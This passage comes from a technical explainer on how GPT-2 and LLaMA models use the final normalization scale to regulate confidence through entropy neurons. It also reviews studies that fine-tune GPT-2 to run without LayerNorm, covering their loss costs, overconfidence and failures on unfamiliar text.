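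In LLaMA2 7B, the team also replaced the activations of last-layer neurons with their averages over 4,000 tokens and checked how often the top prediction changed. Replacing the activations of neurons that act through the scale changed the entropy but rarely the predicted token, so a test that only checks the top token could miss these neurons even if it recomputes the scale.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average leaves its average output in the stream. A neuron that always fired equally strongly would therefore show no effect in this test, although it would still raise the scale. A single fixed scale can account for this constant contribution, but not for variation around the average.

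### What makes the neurons fire

The activity of some entropy neurons depends on the text, and repetition has a particularly strong effect. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model becomes much more confident in the second copy because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict what followed it. One entropy neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, also becomes much more active in the second copy. Limiting its activation to its average from the first copy lowered the entropy by up to 70%. With naturally repeated phrases of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20%.

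The neuron responds to the induction heads. Forcing the most important head to attend only to the first token cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing that head's output with its average over the repeated passages left the activation at about 8. So the neuron seems to respond to a general sign that the text is repeating, not to the particular token being copied. The heads probably influence the neuron through intermediate components.

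The final scale can therefore depend on the kind of text in a way that the model uses. All else being equal, the scale is larger when a passage is repeated than when it first appears, so a fixed scale measured on ordinary prose would make the model too confident on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues did not measure the scale, and other components could offset part of the difference.

The same neuron also limits losses outside repeated text. On ordinary web text, it slightly raised the loss where GPT-2 Small predicted correctly and lowered it where the model was confidently wrong. At the token "Mes", for example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting spike in loss.

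Models can also regulate confidence without changing the normalization scale. Stolfo and colleagues describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequency distribution. These neurons change the logits directly, so their effect is still visible when the scale is frozen.

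### Confidence in models without normalization

If entropy neurons act through the final scale, they should stop working in a model that divides by a constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 were the strongest candidates in the original model, in a fine-tuned control that kept normalization, and in the model without normalization. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

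In the original model, replacing each of the three neurons individually raised the loss, most of all for 3144. The effect was weaker in the control and disappeared in the model without normalization. Replacing all three at once in the original model lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without normalization, the neurons kept their large weights and still wrote into the null space, but their output could no longer affect the logits.

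Baroni and colleagues also measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is right 76% of the time when it is 80% confident, the gap is 0.04.

| Model | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, original | 2.86 | 0.019 |
| GPT-2 Medium, without normalization | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 XL, original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
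| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned with normalization | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL, without normalization | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The paper gives the first calibration error as 0.0019, but the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended value is almost certainly 0.019.

The loss of the entropy neurons probably explains only part of the overconfidence in GPT-2 Medium. Entropy fell by 11.5% without normalization, while disabling the three strongest neurons lowered it by only about 3%, though weaker neurons may also contribute. Some of the fall may also come from fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with normalization in place lowered entropy more than removing normalization did, and calibration error rose only slightly without normalization. It is therefore unclear how much overconfidence the removal itself causes in the largest model.

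Baroni and colleagues suspect that other factors also contribute, since attention and the MLPs have to process more varied inputs when nothing normalizes them. When they disabled the top three neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the model without normalization, at about 2.785. But the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, which they take as evidence of a more complex cause. Two models with the same average entropy can still be confident at different tokens. The remaining gap could also come from worse predictions rather than poor calibration.

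They report GPT-2 XL as an exception, where disabling the top three neurons in the original model raised its confidence "rather than" lowering it. But the lower entropy in GPT-2 Medium also means higher confidence, so this isn't an exception as worded. They may have meant that entropy rose in GPT-2 XL, which could happen if the neurons were often less active than their average.

The final normalization also limits how confident a model can be. It gives every vector the same length before the learned gain, so for given weights the gap between two logits has a maximum. A constant divisor removes this limit. On three of 10,000 passages from The Pile, the GPT-2 XL model without normalization had losses in the millions at single tokens. All three passages contained tokens or combinations of tokens missing from the model's fine-tuning data.

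*Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) offers another reason for overconfidence that does not involve particular neurons. Without a final normalization to cancel the change in scale, a model can lower its loss on tokens it already predicts correctly by increasing the residual stream norm. For example, doubling the logits 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.867 to 0.982. The paper calls this "logit chasing" and counteracts it with an extra loss term that pulls the scale towards a fixed target.

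### Evidence from newer and larger models

*Confidence Regulation Neurons* tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters, and there seems to be no published ablation of entropy neurons in a larger one.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons explain why models become more or less confident after post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions. It identifies entropy neurons as the ten with the lowest logit variance among the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norms. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, and the shared neurons had very similar weight norms and logit variances. The paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

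The weights alone aren't enough to support that conclusion, because the same neurons could fire more or less often after post-training. Baroni and colleagues found the same entropy neurons, with the same distinctive weights, in a model where they had no effect. A better test would be to replace the neurons' activations in the model before and after post-training and compare the changes in entropy.

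### The scale as a signal in earlier layers

In principle, a component could do the same before any sublayer by writing in a direction that the sublayer doesn't read, which would shrink the rest of the sublayer's input. If the scale at a token rose by a factor of 1.25 before attention, that token's attention scores would all shrink by the same factor, apart from bias terms, and its attention would spread more evenly. A smaller input to an MLP could keep neurons from reaching their thresholds.

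The clearest case in trained models is the spike token, whose massive activations make the rest of its vector almost vanish after normalization. But later sublayers also read the massive activations, so the effect doesn't come only from the scale. For ordinary tokens, there is very little direct evidence that neurons act through the scale. Stolfo and colleagues chose to study only the last layer, because its neurons reach the unembedding without passing through other layers. Baroni and colleagues cite a 2022 study showing that LayerNorm can compute complicated nonlinear functions in toy models, but that doesn't show that language models use LayerNorm this way.

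GPT-2 models without normalization lose little accuracy, which suggests that earlier layers do not depend heavily on such a signal. But fine-tuning could have replaced it with something else.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* describes a model that stores the residual stream's norm separately from its direction. No layer takes the norm as input, but the model multiplies the logits by it at the output, so a larger norm makes the prediction more confident. This is the opposite of an entropy neuron's effect. Deeper models ended with larger norms and therefore lower temperatures. This shows that a model can learn to set its own temperature through the norm, but it is weak evidence about pre-norm models, which divide the norm out before computing the logits.

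## Fine-tuning models to run on one fixed scale

GPT-2 stops working if researchers suddenly replace all of its normalization scales with one constant per layer. If they make the change gradually and keep training the model, it recovers most of its performance. The finished model divides by the same constants at every token of every prompt, so this is the strongest available test of a single fixed scale.

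### Why replacing every scale at once fails

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, observed that scales vary little between prompts, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens, which separate documents. This suggested dividing by the average scale instead. When the average replaced the scale in every normalization layer of GPT-2 Small at once, the model broke and further training did not recover it. Its loss either stayed far above 20 or became NaN (not a number). A model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$.

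If a token's scale is 20% above the constant divisor, the next sublayer receives an input that is 20% too long. The token's value vectors, which carry the information that attention moves between tokens, are then also 20% too long. An attention score is the dot product of a query from one token and a key from another, so if both are 20% too long, the score is 44% too large, apart from bias terms. The resulting errors enter the residual stream, and the next constant divisor does not correct them.

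The first token makes the problem much worse. In GPT-2 Medium its norm is about ten times that of other tokens, so a divisor that suits ordinary tokens would make its value vectors about ten times too long. More than half of the heads attend strongly to this token, and they would add these oversized vectors to later positions.

Heimersheim found that value vectors were more sensitive to fixing the scale than queries and keys, so he split the normalization before attention into two, one for queries and keys and one for values, and fixed the scale for values later. Values are probably more sensitive because nothing limits their length, whereas attention weights always add up to 1, so wrong queries and keys can only redistribute attention.

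Heimersheim also gave the first token and end-of-text tokens a second, larger constant, and removed these special cases near the end of training. While they were in place, one run replaced all 36 scales inside the 12 layers in a single step and replaced the final normalization's scale later. Its loss recovered to 3.13 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, compared with 3.095 for the original GPT-2 Small. His best run replaced the scales one at a time and reached 3.000.

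### One normalization layer at a time

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. They replace each LayerNorm with

$$\gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a constant and everything else is as before. After the replacement, the whole operation folds into the neighbouring weights, so the model no longer contains any normalization.

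The constant is the average scale over all tokens in a training batch. This average drifts as the weights change, so the researchers recompute it for each batch and fix it only when they make the replacement. For the two larger models, whose batches are too small to give a reliable average, they use a running average that gives recent batches more weight.

Fine-tuning replaces the normalization scales with fixed values one at a time. It starts with the scale before the MLP in each layer, from the first layer to the last. It then does the same for the queries and keys, then for the values, and finally replaces the scale before the unembedding. The loss usually jumps after a replacement, so training continues for a few steps before the next one. In GPT-2 XL, the 145 replacements run from step 50 to step 722, four steps apart for the MLPs, queries and keys and six steps apart for the values.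 Training stops at step 800.

The largest jumps in loss occur during the MLP replacements, which come first, but gradients explode most often during the value scale replacements. In some experiments, the researchers could replace all the MLP scales at once, or all the query and key scales at once, but they always had to leave gaps between replacements of the value scales.

The amount of fine-tuning data needed grows more slowly than model size. At about half a million tokens per step, GPT-2 Small needs about 157 million tokens and GPT-2 XL about 413 million, 2.6 times as many for a model with 12 times as many parameters. Computing time grows faster, from 1.5 to 26 GPU hours. These figures exclude tuning the training settings, which Baroni and colleagues describe as expensive for the larger models.

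#### Evening out the scales

A version of the procedure that only replaced scales worked for GPT-2 Small but failed for larger models. Baroni and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t,p}\big[(\sigma(t,p)-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

Here $\sigma(t,p)$ is the scale at the final normalization, and $\hat\sigma$ is its average over all tokens except the first token and end-of-text tokens. The penalty still applies to those excluded tokens, so it pushes their scales towards the average of the others. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 for the two smaller models and 0.01 for GPT-2 XL.

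This penalty can put strong pressure on the model. If the final scales in GPT-2 Small average 16 with a standard deviation of 2, the penalty is $0.1 \times 2^2 = 0.4$, more than a tenth of the model's next-token prediction loss.

The penalty fell quickly at the start of training, which Baroni and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to keep its scales consistent. But halving every final scale would also divide the penalty by four, without making the scales any more even relative to each other. As long as the final normalization is in place, this would leave the logits unchanged. The norms of the first token, described below, are better evidence that the scales became more even.

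### The cost in loss

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers a model's loss on that text whether or not the model keeps its normalization. Baroni and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a control for each model, keeping its normalization intact and using the same number of steps and the same learning rates.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without normalization | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
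| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

*Loss on OpenWebText, from Baroni and colleagues. Lower is better.*

All four models without normalization beat the original GPT-2 of the same size, but none beats its control. For GPT-2 XL, the difference of 0.025 corresponds to a perplexity about 2.6% higher than the control's, and for GPT-2 Small the perplexity is about 7% higher.

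On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the original models instead have a lower loss than the versions without normalization. Baroni and colleagues removed passages containing tokens missing from OpenWebText, such as tabs. On the remaining passages, GPT-2 Large has a loss of 2.516 without normalization, compared with 2.435 for the original. Most of that difference comes from fine-tuning on web text, since the control, which was fine-tuned with normalization, has a loss of 2.507.

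Longer training doesn't seem to close the gap to the control. Baroni and colleagues expected it to, but the gap stayed about the same throughout fine-tuning. Heimersheim's results for GPT-2 Small fit this. His best model, trained for 1,200 steps, was 0.034 worse than its control. A model trained for 2,450 steps was 0.032 worse than a control trained for 2,000. Both gaps are about half the 0.067 in the table, but Heimersheim used a different schedule and no auxiliary loss, so longer training may not explain the difference.

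Heimersheim used published scaling laws to estimate that a loss increase of 0.05 is like shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 million to 93 million parameters. He would not expect anyone to accept that increase in a commercial model, but his aim was a model that is easier to study.

### Replacing all the scales together, but slowly

Heimersheim had suggested mixing the real scale with the constant and slowly shifting the balance, which might avoid the jumps in loss. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, do this for all layers at once. Leaving out centering, gains and biases, each layer computes

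$$g\,\frac{x}{\sigma(x)} + (1-g)\,c\,x$$

The gate $g$ is the same in every layer. It starts at 1, which gives ordinary normalization, and falls smoothly to 0, which leaves only multiplication by the constant $c$. In GPT-2 XL, it falls between steps 50 and 700. The method works for all four models, so the earlier failures seem to come from replacing the scales suddenly, not from replacing them all together.

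They choose $c$ to make the two terms agree as closely as possible when the gate starts to fall. If all the gains are equal, the best value is

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

This corresponds to dividing by the average scale times $1 + \mathrm{CV}^2$, where CV is the coefficient of variation. At a CV of 15%, the best divisor is about 2% above the average. But outliers affect it much more than they affect the average. If the first of 1,024 tokens has ten times the scale of the others, the average is 0.9% above the others' scale and the best divisor is 8.7% above it.

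The choice of constant matters less at the end of training than at the start, because the gains keep changing and can make up for a constant that is too large or too small for every token. They can't change the length of one token's vector without changing the others.

To counteract the "logit chasing" described in the previous section, Kanavalau and colleagues add a penalty that pulls every token's final scale towards a fixed target, which they measure before the gate starts to fall. Unlike the auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues, this penalty doesn't reward shrinking all the scales together. They trained one version with no normalization and another that keeps the final normalization.

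| Model | Method | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered | The Pile, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Baroni and colleagues | +0.014 | +0.009 | +0.127 |
| GPT-2 Large | Gate, no normalization left | −0.001 | −0.026 | +0.031 |
| GPT-2 Large | Gate, final normalization kept | +0.004 | −0.016 | +0.163 |
| GPT-2 XL | Baroni and colleagues | +0.025 | +0.017 | +127.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | Gate, no normalization left | +0.051 | +0.018 | +0.183 |
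| GPT-2 XL | Gate, final normalization kept | +0.035 | +0.002 | +0.063 |

*Difference in loss from the fine-tuned control with normalization. Negative numbers are better than the control.*

With the gate, GPT-2 Large matches its control on OpenWebText and slightly beats it on the filtered Pile, so the persistent gap that Baroni and colleagues found may depend on the method. A gap remains in GPT-2 XL. Neither method is clearly better on familiar text, but the last column differs greatly from the others.

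### The failure on unfamiliar text

Baroni and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL without normalization has an average loss of 130 on the complete Pile, compared with 2.44 for the original model. The median losses are close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so almost all tokens are unaffected. The three passages mentioned in the previous section cause the whole increase in average loss. Their tokens must have an average loss of more than 400,000 to raise the average over 10.2 million tokens that far.

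The three passages are a legal opinion, a Go program and a C++ header file. The trouble starts at a form feed (a control character that marks a page break), a tab and a newline, each directly after a newline. The form feed and the tab do not occur in OpenWebText.

The errors also spread to ordinary text. In the Go program, the first tab has a loss of 51, and the losses then stay mostly below 20 until they jump from 11 to about 600,000 between one token and the next. After the jump, even the words of a plain English comment have losses between about 10,000 and 220,000.

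A likely explanation is that the residual stream at one token became extremely long. Fine-tuning had adjusted the scales only on text like OpenWebText, so nothing kept the scale near the constant on unfamiliar combinations of tokens. Normalization in an ordinary model would shorten such a vector before any head read it, but here heads at later positions would read it at full length and pass the excess on. Baroni and colleagues did not publish the scales in these passages, which would test this explanation.

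A model can run on a fixed scale without such extreme failures. With the gate and no normalization left, GPT-2 XL has a loss of 2.65 on the complete Pile. This is 0.183 worse than the control, ten times the difference on the filtered version. In all six rows of the table, the models do worse relative to their controls on the complete Pile than on the filtered one. In GPT-2 Small, the differences are larger on the filtered Pile.

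Failures like this are hard to see in a median or in a test on familiar text. A researcher who uses one of these models to study code, for example, would first need to check its loss on that code.

### What changes inside the models

Without normalization, the first token in GPT-2 Medium keeps a norm of about 300 to 500. In the fine-tuned control, the norm still rises to about 3,600, so fine-tuning alone does not cause the lower norm.

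This change doesn't require the auxiliary loss either, since Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without that loss. They suggest that the model adapts to the constant divisor by reducing the differences between tokens' norms. A constant divisor doesn't shrink the first token's vector more than the others, so a norm of 3,600 there would disrupt every sublayer that reads it.

Without normalization, the large norms shrink by a factor of seven or more, but fewer than a fifth of the attention sinks disappear. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls from 55.3% in the original model (confidence interval 53.1–58.1%) to 45.3% (42.0–48.5%). The intervals do not overlap, so the fall is probably real. Fine-tuning may account for part of it, because Baroni and colleagues compare the rate with that of the original model and not of the control. The persistence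 of most sinks agrees with the experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which models kept their sinks after a different normalization had shrunk their spikes.

Fixing the scale makes direct logit attribution exact, but it does not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt to another.

### Why success doesn't show that the original scales were constant

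The fine-tuned models run on a single fixed scale partly because training changed their scales to suit it. The flattened norm of the first token shows this directly, and the auxiliary loss explicitly rewards even scales. A constant is a good approximation in the finished models, but this is weak evidence of how good it was before fine-tuning.

Heimersheim notes that without fine-tuning, the original GPT-2 Small "absolutely does not work" when constants replace its scales. The first token and end-of-text tokens could be enough to cause this failure, so it doesn't show that the scale varies too much across ordinary tokens. A cleaner test would leave the weights unchanged, keep the real scale at the first and end-of-text tokens, use one constant per layer for all the others, and measure the loss.

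Heimersheim argues that because GPT-2 adapts so easily, researchers who treat the normalization as linear are probably not missing important behaviour. This is a reasonable conclusion about what normalization is needed for, but it does not make their estimates accurate. Their error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small is still about half the true effect, however well a fine-tuned version performs without normalization. A model can also use its varying scale for something it could do without. For example, the confidence neurons stop working without normalization, but average loss rises only slightly.

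Baroni and colleagues concluded in the 2025 version of their paper that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". They retitled it *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. In the new abstract, they report the same increase of 0.03 for GPT-2 XL but conclude only that normalization is not essential for comparable performance in these models. The evidence supports this narrower claim better, since LayerNorm could play a substantial role and still be replaceable.

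Heimersheim says he does not know whether findings about the new models transfer to the originals, and Baroni and colleagues recommend caution because the internals are similar but not identical. Anything that involves the first token's norm, the confidence neurons or the model's certainty has clearly changed.

### Results beyond GPT-2

Two other experiments from 2026 use different models, but neither is larger than GPT-2 XL. Kanavalau and colleagues applied their gate while training models with 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. After the gate closed, the loss was 0.7–1.5% higher than with normalization if the final normalization was kept, and 0.8–1.8% higher if it was also removed. The second range excludes a run with an unusually high loss, one of six at its model size. So a model doesn't need a long period of ordinary training first,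 at least at this size.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) aims at explanations of circuits that a solver can check. The paper starts from a model about the size of GPT-2 Small that uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give tokens an attention weight of exactly zero. Fine-tuning on 1.3 billion tokens replaced all 25 normalizations with constant scales, and the loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.0087 from its value before fine-tuning. That comparison may understate how much removing normalization hurt performance. In the experiments by Baroni and colleagues, GPT-2 Small's loss was 0.021 lower than before fine-tuning but 0.067 higher than its control's.

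No published result seems to cover models larger than 1.5 billion parameters. In their conference slides, Baroni, Khara and colleagues list as open questions whether the method generalizes to larger models and what causes the overconfidence and the instability during training.

Spike tokens are one reason to expect newer models to be harder to convert. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's norm peaks at 310 times the usual level, so a constant that suits the ordinary tokens would at first give the next sublayer an input hundreds of times too large. Kanavalau and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't test outliers of this size. Models trained with sandwich normalization might be easier to convert, because it can make the spikes much smaller.
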